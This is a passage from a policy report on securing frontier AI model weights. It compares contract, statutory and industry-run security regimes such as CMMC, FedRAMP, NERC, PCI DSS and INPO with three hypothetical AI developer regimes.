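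A larger settlement followed on 3 November 2026, during the CMMC pause. ILC Dover and a sister company, which supplied the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, agreed to pay $13 million, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government alleged that they had gone without written security plans for long periods, submitted inaccurate assessments and stored defence information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required standard. It did not allege any theft. A supplier can therefore pay heavily for a false statement even if no breach occurs, which makes the law a better deterrent than one that applies only after a breach.

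But the alleged failures ran from January 2018 to October 2024, and the settlement came two years after that. An insider or an investigator has to discover the falsehood, and government lawyers have to show that the company knew. The law also punishes dishonesty, not weak security, so a supplier that truthfully reports a poor score has made no false claim, and it is up to the buyer to refuse the contract. Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* expects these investigations to continue while outside audits are on hold. They may be the main reason to take a self-assessment seriously during that time.

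### FedRAMP: one approval for many agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, covers suppliers that run software and store data for the government on their own machines. Before then, each agency had to judge each cloud service for itself. FedRAMP lets agencies reuse one set of evidence about a service. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, runs the programme, which Congress put into law in 2022.

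A service's impact tier depends on how much harm would follow if someone stole, altered or blocked access to the data. The harm would be limited at Low, serious at Moderate, and severe or catastrophic at High. A Low service must meet about 150 security controls and a High one more than 400. In the traditional process, the provider writes a plan explaining how it meets the controls, and an accredited third-party assessor tests the service. An agency willing to accept the remaining risk then grants an authorization to operate, which is the formal approval to use the service. Other agencies can rely on the same documentation when they grant their own authorizations.

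After approval, the provider must scan its systems for vulnerabilities every month, report what it finds and how it is fixing it, and pay for a new assessment every year. This is much closer monitoring than under CMMC, whose certificates last three years. If the provider neglects serious faults, FedRAMP can suspend or revoke its status and agencies can withdraw their approvals, which directly hurts its sales.

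The programme is also slow and expensive. In a January 2024 report, GAO found that providers and agencies estimated the cost of an authorization at anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted different things. Providers had trouble finding an agency to sponsor them, and both sides complained of waiting for responses. Major agencies' authorizations nonetheless rose by about 60 per cent between July 2019 and April 2023.

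Agencies also bought services that the programme had not authorized, even though White House policy required them to use it. In 2019, 15 of the 24 major agencies told GAO that they did not always use it, and the problem persisted in the 2024 report. This weakens the arrangement, because a provider has less reason to spend a million dollars on an authorization if its customers will buy without one.

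FedRAMP 20x, a reform announced in March 2025, aims to cut the delay. It replaces much of the written description with evidence that software can collect and check automatically, and its pilot allowed providers to apply without an agency sponsor. Automated checks can run every day and suit questions such as whether every account uses multifactor authentication, but they are less useful for finding out whether an intruder could bribe an administrator. Defence suppliers must use cloud services of at least Moderate standard for CUI, and the Cyber AB complained in August 2026 that they struggle to tell whether a provider's status is valid while the old and new versions of the programme coexist.

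### Classified work and the freedom to decline

The National Industrial Security Program sets the strictest conditions, which apply to companies that handle classified information. A company needs a facility clearance, which it can seek only if an agency or a cleared contractor has classified work for it. Its key managers need personal clearances, and it must disclose foreign ownership or influence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects it, and if it fails badly enough, it can lose the clearance and the work that depends on it.

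No company has to accept these terms. A software firm that does not want government inspectors or limits on its foreign investors can stay out of classified work and sell to everyone else. But strict terms do not guarantee that the buyer will be diligent. The 2019 audit found that classified information had spilled into a contractor's commercial cloud and webmail and stayed there unprotected for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible agency acted promptly.

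### Do small suppliers leave?

When the department suspended the CMMC audits, it said that the programme was "forcing innovative companies out" of the defence industry, and cited reports from the Small Business Administration (SBA). According to the law firm Troutman (2026), the SBA estimated that third-party certification would cost a small firm up to about $593,800. In its 2024 rule, the department had estimated about $105,000 over three years. Much of the difference depends on which costs are counted, as the department left out the cost of the security measures themselves on the grounds that the older clause already required suppliers to have them.

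A quote that one company received falls between the two. At the November hearing, the head of SmartCert said his five-person firm had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare, pay an assessor and fix anything that would stop it from passing, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. A machine shop that sells $1 million of parts a year to defence firms and keeps 8 per cent as profit would spend two and a half years of its defence profits on that bill, for a certificate that lasts three years. A company with a hundred times the sales and the same profit margin could pay five times as much and lose an eighth of one year's profit.

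There is little evidence that many small firms have left because of CMMC, though some may plausibly do so. The department's announcement gave no count. GAO found that the number of small businesses winning defence contracts fell by 43 per cent between fiscal years 2011 and 2020, but no supplier needed a CMMC certificate then, so the decline must have had other causes. The Cyber AB points out that about 80 per cent of its assessment firms are small businesses that had to meet the same standard, though these firms had an unusual reason to pay for it because passing let them sell assessments.

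Another problem with the department's argument is that the pause removes only the checking, which both sides agree costs far less than implementing the standard. A small firm saves the whole $200,000 only if it was not doing the work it had already promised to do. If the measures are unaffordable, the better remedy is to help firms pay for them or to reduce the number of firms that need them.

The help so far is modest. In *The CMMC Phase II Suspension*, Verna mentions a free National Security Agency service that blocks connections to known malicious websites for small and medium-sized defence contractors. Verna works for Akamai, which supplies the service. Witnesses at the hearing wanted secure online workspaces where small suppliers could use sensitive drawings without building their own protected networks, and The Cyber AB has suggested tax credits or grants. The cheapest proposal is for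 the department to mark CUI accurately. Suppliers now protect whole packages of documents because nobody has told them which pages need protection, and the task force reportedly concluded that clearer marking would do most to reduce the number of firms facing these costs.

### When the contract gives the buyer leverage

Many suppliers kept working on compliance after the deadline was lifted. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments. Most respondents were still working towards Level 2 or already had it, and security spending had barely changed. Redspin's respondents were probably keener on certification than the average supplier. But the result makes sense for companies that depend on defence work, because they expect the audits to return in some form and cannot easily replace the customer.

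A supplier with many other customers can more easily refuse the government's security terms, which is why Mitch and colleagues, who sketch an extension of FedRAMP to AI developers, rate this approach only "medium" for security and for compliance. A large AI developer could easily afford an assessment that would bankrupt a machine shop, so cost alone is unlikely to make it give up federal contracts. It might give them up if the requirements slowed its research or restricted whom it could hire, because most of its revenue comes from companies and consumers.

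A supplier's dependence on the buyer is not enough by itself to ensure security. The nine companies in the 2019 audit all had defence contracts worth at least $1 million, but they still lacked basic protections because nobody checked. FedRAMP has used outside assessors from the beginning, and its main weakness has been that agencies buy unapproved services anyway. Contract conditions work best where the supplier needs the sale, someone independent tests its claims and the buyer is willing to refuse the purchase.

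Security requirements in federal contracts protect what matters to the government as a buyer. CMMC covers the systems that hold the government's information, and FedRAMP covers the cloud service that an agency uses. An AI developer could satisfy either while keeping its newest, unreleased model on a research network that no federal assessor examines. To protect that model, the contract would have to cover the developer's weights and research systems as well as the government's data.

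## Security rules written by industries themselves

Some industries have written their own rules and policed their own members without a statute or government contract requiring it. American electricity companies began doing this after a blackout in 1965 and later asked Congress to make their rules compulsory. The big card networks impose security rules on every business that handles card payments, but the checks on most of them are weak. Nuclear operators set up the most demanding body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, though it deals with safety (preventing accidents) rather than security against attackers.

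### The electric grid: from peer pressure to fines

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Three years later, on the advice of federal officials, utilities formed a council to write common standards for keeping the grid running. It is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, describe an early system that relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. The self-interest was real, because utilities share power when demand is high. As FERC's *Reliability Explainer* points out, a problem in one place can black out another area hundreds of miles away. (FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.)

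This system came under strain in the 1990s, as the industry opened to competition. Utilities that had cooperated with their neighbours now had more reason to worry about what reliability cost them. Some did not fully follow the standards, according to Mitch and colleagues, and NERC had no legal power to enforce them. A NERC panel and an Energy Department task force both concluded that the rules had to become mandatory. In 1999 NERC's board approved draft legislation to do this, with support from a broad coalition of industry groups. Members of Congress put the text into several bills, but none passed.

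On 14 August 2003, another blackout hit more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. NERC's president told ENR, in *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*, that either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong. Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's standards and that the violations had contributed directly to the blackout. Congress made the standards enforceable in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, using NERC's text almost word for word. Getting the law had taken six years and a disaster, even though the industry was asking for regulation. The early drafting probably saved time later, since FERC needed only about 18 months to set up a reliability office, certify NERC as the official standards body and approve its first 83 standards.

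Under the Act, NERC and its members still write the standards, but FERC has to approve them. FERC can also order NERC to address a particular problem, though it leaves the wording to NERC. Regional bodies check compliance. NERC can fine a company after filing a notice with FERC, and the company then has 30 days to ask for a review. FERC can also impose fines itself. The limit was originally $1 million per violation per day and now rises with inflation. Fines would usually be much lower than the limit, because the Act requires a penalty to reflect how serious the violation was and to take account of prompt efforts to fix it.

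Industry drafting can be slow, because the companies that vote on a standard will have to pay to comply with it. In 2023 FERC ordered new standards for equipment that connects to the grid through inverters, such as solar panels and batteries. Members voted down one proposal several times because they disagreed about exempting older equipment that would be extremely expensive to upgrade. They passed a revised version as FERC's deadline approached and NERC's board prepared to step in if they did not. NERC has acknowledged that companies' wish to limit their compliance risk can stall new standards. First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, conclude that FERC steps in when the industry cannot produce a standard in time. An AI developer may release several models in a year, so an industry body writing AI standards without a regulator's deadline could easily fall behind.

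The federally approved cybersecurity standards were also incomplete. In 2019 GAO compared them with the government's own best-practice guide, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, on 12 categories covering how companies identify risks and protect their systems. The standards fully addressed only one category, controlling who has access. They partially addressed seven, including data security and the supply chain, and did not address two, one of which was having a strategy for managing risk.

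Power generators have to meet the full set of cyber standards only above a certain threshold. GAO's *Preparing for Evolving Cybersecurity Threats Facing the U.S. Electric Grid* (2019) reports that the analysis behind that threshold did not consider a coordinated attack on several smaller targets in different parts of the country. FERC agreed with GAO's recommendations to evaluate this risk and consider fuller standards. A training-compute threshold for AI developers could have a similar flaw if its designers looked at each firm separately, because an attacker might reach several small developers through one shared supplier.

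### Payment cards: rules enforced by contract

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council. Its Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Its 12 requirements break down into 79 more detailed ones. Among other things, an organisation must protect its network with a firewall, replace default passwords, protect stored card numbers, encrypt card data in transit, fix known software flaws, restrict physical access to the data and test its defences.

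Federal law does not require compliance with the standard, although a few states, including Nevada and Minnesota, refer to it in their laws. The card networks enforce it through contracts. A shop needs an account with a bank that can receive card payments, and the bank requires proof of compliance. The bank has to satisfy the card networks to remain a member. A shop that loses its account can no longer take cards, which could force an online shop to close.

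How a company proves compliance depends on its size. Companies with more than six million card transactions a year need an on-site audit by an approved assessor, as do some with between one and six million. The rest fill in a questionnaire about their own security and have an outside company scan their systems over the internet every three months. Most online merchants are in this group, so the system depends heavily on the scans.

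Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how well the scans work. They built an online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. The council's rules require a business to fix 26 of those 29. They then ordered scans from six companies, four of which the council had approved. After each scan they fixed only what the company told them to fix, and repeated the process until the shop passed.

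All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws and passed the shop with 7 remaining. Two of the approved companies, which used the same scanning system, passed it with 18 remaining, including 7 that the system had detected but the researchers did not have to fix. None of the six noticed that the shop sent customers' sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. Six companies are too few to show how the whole market performs, but the four approved ones had all passed the council's own test for scanning companies.

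The researchers also ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. Much of that figure comes from the 63 per cent of sites that loaded code from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it, a fault that takes some effort to exploit. Flaws that an attacker could exploit immediately were less common. For example, 14 per cent of sites sent sensitive information unencrypted, and 9 per cent ran a vulnerable version of a remote-access program. The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, so they could not tell how many had flaws that a scanner missed and how many had a bank that never looked at the reports. The tests date from 2019, and the council has revised the standard since then.

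Part of the problem is that merchants, like defence suppliers, choose and pay the companies that check them. A strict scanning company may lose customers to a lenient one. Prices among the approved companies started at $250 a year. The council limits this problem by testing the companies, changing the tests so that they cannot prepare for them, and removing poor performers from its list. The banks are supposed to review the results, but there are millions of reports and questionnaires every quarter, and Rahaman and colleagues doubt that anyone checks them properly.

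The questionnaires are even harder to verify. The longest has 340 questions, and an outside scanner could check the answers to only 31. A merchant that lies appears to face no direct legal penalty, though a card network may fine it if a breach later exposes the truth. Defence suppliers that exaggerate their security face a much greater risk under the False Claims Act. On-site audits cover more but do not guarantee security. The retailer Target was officially compliant in 2013, when it lost the details of 40 million cards.

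### Nuclear operators: inspection by colleagues

Utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they believed one more accident could ruin all of them. Membership is voluntary, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants.

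INPO's main tool is peer review, in which INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visit a site and examine how it operates. Between visits, it collects data on equipment, power output and unusual events. Companies can use this data to compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). If reviewers find a large enough gap, INPO issues a formal notice of an area for improvement. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that this process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

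Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until senior executives reviewed the arrangement and gave INPO more power, according to a slide presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. Its reports are confidential, which makes it easier for plant staff to be frank but leaves the public unable to judge the results. If a plant does not improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Its pressure has led to leadership changes and can lead to a shutdown.

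A poor rating also raises a plant's insurance costs. Insurers use INPO's practices as a reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. A good rating has commercial value beyond insurance. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. INPO says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a review that prevents one may pay for itself. AI developers can expect less of this kind of benefit from protecting model weights, because preventing a theft does not make a model run better and managers may never know that anyone attempted one.

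Camacho notes that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO's creation. The NRC regulated the same plants throughout, so INPO cannot take all the credit. The two also depend on each other. The NRC has left some oversight of training to INPO, and Nieh has defended a plan to reduce inspections at power plants by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is risky if the threat of federal action helps keep the culture strong. After the BP oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered an INPO-style body for offshore drilling, but the commission's co-chairman said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

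New companies are testing INPO's influence over the industry. When Camacho wrote, only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department programme for new types of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, though some others said they might join later. A former NRC official told him that newcomers have not seen the benefits and are more likely to regard INPO as red tape. They also have less to protect, since a start-up with only a design on paper has no electricity sales to lose if the public turns against nuclear power.

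### Would it work among AI rivals?

These bodies shared some advantages that help explain why their members accepted the rules, although the card networks had little government authority behind them.

| Body | Why members depend on one another | Who can punish a member | Public power behind the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC | One utility's fault can spread across the grid | NERC and FERC, through fines | Statute since 2005 |
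| PCI council | Theft at one business leads to fraud elsewhere | Banks and card networks, through fines or loss of service | Little, apart from some state laws |
| INPO | One accident could turn the public against every plant | INPO through company boards, insurers through premiums | The NRC can close a plant |

Frontier AI developers depend on one another less than utilities do. If a state steals one firm's weights, the other firms' models keep working. The theft could even help them by driving the victim's customers to them. But it could also hurt them if the thief uses the model to compete with everyone, or if a disaster leads the government to restrict the whole industry. Mitch and colleagues suggest that one developer's negligence could undermine trust in all of them.

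In the hypothetical theft from the start of the report, the developer lost $1 billion and everyone else lost $20 billion, and a $100 million security programme would have cut the chance of the theft by five percentage points. Suppose four rivals would each bear $300 million of the public's loss. The programme is then worth $110 million to the five firms together (5 per cent of $2.2 billion), so a body acting for all of them should require it. But if each rival would instead gain $100 million in new business, the programme is worth only $30 million to the group. In both cases, a body acting for its members would ignore nearly all of the public's loss. INPO's members had a stronger reason to prevent accidents, because an accident would hurt both the public and the industry.

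Competition weakens peer pressure. Utilities relied on it for decades, but their own council stopped believing it would work once they had to compete, and AI developers have competed from the beginning. Rivalry would also complicate peer review. A nuclear plant loses little by letting another utility's engineers inspect it, whereas an AI developer could reveal a valuable training method in one conversation. An industry body for AI would probably need its own inspectors, with strict limits on whom they could work for afterwards.

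It is also unclear who could punish a developer that broke the rules. Card networks can punish shops because every shop needs them and they do not compete with shops. Cloud companies and chip makers have some power over AI developers, but using it would mean turning away very large customers. Some cloud companies also build frontier models, so rivals might suspect their motives, and no cloud company could cut off a developer that runs its own data centres, as Google does. Insurers are more neutral, but they would have influence only if developers bought enough cover to care about the price. Large business customers could demand a certificate but, like federal agencies, would mainly want protection for their own data.

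Having few members would make checking easier. An AI body could make long visits to every developer and stage attacks on them, instead of relying on $250 scans. But each member would be harder to replace, and if one of six left, it might be the developer with the most dangerous model. The body would therefore be under pressure to keep its rules mild enough for everyone to stay. Mitch and colleagues rate industry-led certification for AI as "medium-low" on both security and likely compliance, partly because a firm that stayed out would risk little except its reputation. This is a judgement, since they had no such scheme to measure, but the grid's experience before 2005 supports it.

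Government enforcement could solve the problem of members leaving. Under a statute like the 2005 Act, developers could write the technical rules while a federal agency approved them, set deadlines and fined any firm that refused to comply. An industry body could start drafting before Congress acts, as NERC did, and have standards ready if an incident prompts Congress to legislate. NERC had standards in place before the 2003 blackout, but compliance was voluntary.

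## RAND's three designs for frontier AI developers

Mitch and colleagues used lessons from these older industries to sketch three security regimes for AI developers. SAFE-AI would be a statute, SecureAI a condition of selling to federal agencies, and FASSO a certification scheme run by the developers themselves. All three are hypothetical and many of their figures are illustrative, but they are detailed enough to apply to an example. Suppose a developer called Larkspur has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP (a 3 followed by 26 zeros). It earns $20 billion a year, including $200 million from federal agencies.

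### SAFE-AI: a statute with its own regulator

Under SAFE-AI, Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute. CAISI is a Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with their developers. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions and set the compute thresholds. The institute's staff would review security plans, inspect developers and analyse incident reports.

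Developers would register their models through a secure portal, giving the estimated training compute, the type of model and the source of the computing power. This information would determine which of three tiers each developer falls into.

| Tier | Training compute | Security duties | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 10^26 FLOP | A security plan that meets both prescriptive and outcome-based standards | Regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
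| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | A security plan that meets the prescriptive standards | Yearly audits |
| 3 | Below 10^23 FLOP | Registration and the prescriptive standards | Self-certification |

The prescriptive standards would form a baseline for everyone and could roughly match SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. The outcome-based standards would aim for SL3 to SL4. One example standard would require a developer to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering its weights. Read literally, this requirement goes beyond SL4, which does not cover the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The regulations would therefore have to specify which state operations a developer must withstand.

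Larkspur would be in Tier 1. It would look for weaknesses in its systems, staff practices and suppliers, then submit a plan for the institute to review and approve. Inspectors would visit its sites, interview engineers and executives, watch how staff train models and respond to incidents, and compare what they find with the plan. Government hackers from the National Security Agency or CISA would also try to break in.

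The company would have to report any significant incident, such as unauthorised access or stolen data, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would regularly scan its network for vulnerabilities and send the institute the results. A quarterly report would cover lesser events, such as attempted intrusions, and how quickly the company detects and responds to them. Employees could report violations confidentially, with legal protection against retaliation.

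The 72-hour rule would not help with thefts that nobody notices, and regulators would have to decide which incidents are significant. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed an incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but "reportable incident" still had no settled definition four years later. The penetration tests and whistleblower reports would partly make up for these weaknesses because they do not rely on managers to notice a problem and admit it.

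### What SAFE-AI's fines would deter

If Larkspur failed an audit, the institute would first give it a corrective action plan with a deadline, such as 90 days for a moderate fault or 30 days for a critical one. Compliance officers would check its progress in monthly video calls. If Larkspur met the deadline, it would return to good standing without a penalty; otherwise, the institute could fine it.

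| Violation | Examples | Suggested penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documents, late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 each |
| Significant | Repeated failure to put core safeguards in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failures, wilful negligence, compromised sensitive systems | $10 million, plus a daily penalty of, for instance, $5 million until the developer fixes the problem |

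For repeated or severe violations, the institute could also halt the training or release of frontier models. It could publish the developer's name and violations in an annual "blacklist".

Suppose government testers find that one engineer's stolen password is enough to copy Larkspur's weights, and the company leaves the fault open for 30 days past the 30-day deadline. It would owe $10 million plus $5 million for each day past the deadline, a total of $160 million, or 0.8 per cent of its annual revenue. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping a developer's total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. Larkspur would reach that cap, $400 million, after 78 days of daily penalties, and further delay would not increase the fine.

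Larkspur takes in about $55 million a day, so the daily penalty is about 9 per cent of its revenue. That is enough to make it fix a fault that would take a few engineers a week. But if the repair would delay a new model by a month and cost $500 million in profit, Larkspur would save money by paying the $160 million and releasing the model on time.

The cap has an odder effect on smaller firms. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, 2 per cent is $10 million, the same as the starting penalty for a critical violation. Daily penalties could not raise the total, so the firm would owe the same amount whether it fixed the fault the next day or the next year. A developer with $100 million in revenue would owe at most $2 million. A start-up with no revenue would owe nothing, even if it had raised billions from investors and trained a Tier 1 model.

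The cap is meant to avoid ruining small developers, which is reasonable, but revenue is a poor measure of what a young AI company can afford. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, handles this better. For serious violations it allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater, so the maximum is never below €20 million. A similar minimum for SAFE-AI's cap would let daily penalties apply to small firms for at least a few days.

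A more serious problem is that developers could avoid fines by meeting their correction deadlines. Larkspur could neglect a safeguard until an inspector noticed, fix it within 30 days and pay nothing. In the invented theft at the start of this report, a $100 million security programme would have cost the developer $50 million more than it could expect to save. A $160 million fine would close that gap if the developer had about a 31 per cent chance of paying it, but a developer that plans to fix whatever inspectors find has almost no chance of paying it. The fines would therefore discourage developers from defying the regulator but give them little reason to spend money on security before an inspection.

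The best defence of the grace period is that companies are more open with inspectors when admitting a fault does not cost them money. Frequent tests would also limit how long a developer could get away with neglecting its security. The power to halt operations is a much stronger threat than the fines. If the institute stopped all of Larkspur's sales, the company would lose 11 times as much revenue each day as it would pay in penalties, and a halt to training could let its rivals overtake it. The institute might hesitate to cut off a service that millions of people use, though, so the fines still need to deter neglect. One improvement would be to deny the grace period to developers that knowingly neglected a core safeguard.

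### SecureAI: approval to sell to federal agencies

SecureAI would not need a new law. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would issue a policy memo, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would add a matching clause to contracts. FedRAMP, which already approves cloud services for federal use, would open an office for AI. A steering board of senior technology officials from agencies that use AI would set policy and approve authorizations.

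This route is quicker than legislation but easier to reverse. Mitch and colleagues wanted the new memo to build on a 2022 memo about software security, which OMB withdrew in January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) criticised the older policy's "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and left each agency to decide what assurance it needed from suppliers. OMB could still create SecureAI with a new memo, but a later administration could withdraw that too.

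SecureAI would cover developers whose models federal agencies use. Agencies already get several frontier models through approved cloud services, but this arrangement does not require developers to apply the full set of federal controls to the systems on which they build the models. SecureAI would extend the requirements to the developers, and their strictness would depend on the data the model handles and the decisions it informs.

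| Tier | Harm if someone compromised the model during development | Examples of government data | Security required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Moderate | Personnel and financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Serious | Law enforcement data, security data on transport and infrastructure | SL4 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Secret and Top Secret intelligence and military data | SL5 |

The FedRAMP office would first decide which tier applied. Larkspur would write a security plan, and an accredited third-party assessor of its choice would test its systems. If the office was satisfied, it would grant an authorization to operate for perhaps two years. During that time Larkspur would have to scan for vulnerabilities, report incidents, undergo periodic audits and arrange a reassessment after every major change to the model. A developer that updates its models every few months could spend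 much of its time being reassessed.

If Larkspur failed to correct a fault, the office could stop it from taking on new federal work, warn the agencies that use its models, or revoke its authorization. SecureAI has no fines of its own, although a developer that knowingly lied in its security plan might be liable under the False Claims Act. Losing all its federal business would cost Larkspur $200 million a year, or 1 per cent of its revenue. That is close to the $160 million fine under SAFE-AI, but Larkspur could choose to give up those sales if the rules became too inconvenient.

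Suppose Larkspur's federal customers use its model only for personnel records. Larkspur would then fall into the Low tier, where the requirements could be as weak as SL1, which is meant to stop amateurs. But theft of the model's weights would be just as dangerous as if an intelligence agency were using the model. SecureAI therefore protects the public well only if the government happens to use the most dangerous models for its most sensitive work.

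### Why the contract regime asks for SL5

If an intelligence agency wanted to use Larkspur's model on Top Secret material, the company would need to meet SL5. SL5 is stricter than anything SAFE-AI aims to require, although Mitch and colleagues describe that statute as setting the highest bar. SecureAI would demand more than SAFE-AI, but of far fewer firms.

Probably no developer could meet this demand today. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. That level of security would have to withstand attackers comparable to 1,000 leading experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The standard's March 2026 draft would keep the weights in isolated enclaves, each within a single building, and strictly limit how much data could leave over the network. Staff would have to move anything larger on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible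 to train one model across several sites. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

The weights of a model that serves both intelligence agencies and ordinary businesses may be stored in two places. Protecting one copy at SL5 does little to prevent theft if the other is in a commercial data centre at SL3. Larkspur would have to protect every copy at SL5 or build a separate model for the government.

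The argument for SecureAI's top tier is that the design is mainly concerned with tampering. Its tiers depend on how much harm would follow if someone secretly altered a model that officials rely on, and a corrupted model in military planning could be disastrous. The agency could help by running a fixed copy in its own secure building with cleared staff, but an attacker could still tamper with the model in the developer's training systems before the agency received it. A practical compromise would be to require SL4 for secret work now, with the government's help, and set a date for SL5. SAFE-AI could not simply adopt SL5 for all of Tier 1, because no developer could then operate legally.

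### FASSO: certification by the industry

The Frontier AI Security Standards Organization, or FASSO, would be a consortium of developers. It could build on two existing groups, the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI. One committee would write the security requirements, another would decide whom to certify, and a third would accredit auditors. A neutral panel would settle disputes between developers and auditors. Government representatives could take part but not vote.

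The standards would probably prescribe specific measures, drawing on RAND's security levels and on NIST SP 800-53, the main federal catalogue of security controls. Developers could use alternatives where a measure did not suit their systems. Larkspur would register its model, assess its own security and then undergo a third-party audit. If the certification committee approved the results, the model would appear in a public registry. Larkspur would have to report security incidents and significant changes to the model, either of which could lead to another audit.

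Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to accept the consortium's decisions. If Larkspur did not fix the password fault, FASSO could suspend or withdraw its certificate and publish a summary of the violation. It could not fine the company or stop it from selling the model, and Larkspur could leave the consortium. The certification committee would include people from rival developers, who might judge Larkspur harshly to hurt a competitor or leniently because their own audits were coming up.

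Mitch and colleagues say that even the electricity and payment card bodies depend on powers authorised by government, which the AI industry lacks. That has been true of electricity since 2005, but payment card rules are enforced mainly through contracts. The best reply on FASSO's behalf may therefore be that its certificate could have force if other companies insisted on it. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* suggests that large buyers, investors and insurers could reward careful developers by building safety criteria into their decisions.

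If customers responsible for 5 per cent of Larkspur's revenue bought only from certified developers, losing the certificate would cost the company $1 billion a year. That is more than six times the SAFE-AI fine in the example. But those customers would have to keep buying only from certified developers even when an uncertified rival offered a better model. A legislature could strengthen the incentive by giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits, though the scheme would then not be purely private.

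FASSO's other advantage is the expertise of the engineers who run these systems. They may know which cheap measures stop the most attacks, and controls that are harder to implement are not always more effective. Developers may also follow rules they helped write more willingly than rules from a regulator. Both benefits are plausible, but they would be of little use if the developer with the weakest security never joined.

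### Training compute as a measure of risk

SAFE-AI's tiers assume that a model trained with more computing power is more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use OpenAI's o1-mini to show where this assumption fails. The small 2024 model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train the o1 models to reason before answering. Such models perform better on many tasks with more computing power to work out an answer, but a training threshold does not count that power. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds and found that none imposed duties based on the computing power used to run a model.

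Developers can also produce strong models with little computing power by building on earlier ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, and fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model and typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the original. Either method could produce a model that is well worth stealing but falls below the Tier 1 threshold.

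These objections are weaker against SAFE-AI than against a law that regulates each model separately, because SAFE-AI puts whole developers into tiers. A company with one model above 10^26 FLOP would have to secure the network where it also keeps its smaller models. For example, the research group Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Anthropic used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Claude Opus 4 and 5 × 10^25 to train Claude Sonnet 4. Only Opus 4 would exceed the threshold, but many of the same defences would presumably protect both models. SAFE-AI could still miss a developer that builds highly capable models without crossing the threshold.

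A compute threshold also requires a rule for what counts as training. Suppose a firm uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data. If generating the data counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the firm is in Tier 1. Otherwise, it is in Tier 2 and avoids government penetration tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. They accept that regulators could answer these questions, but expect firms to exploit the resulting rules. Larkspur, which uses three times the threshold amount of compute, would have little room to do so.

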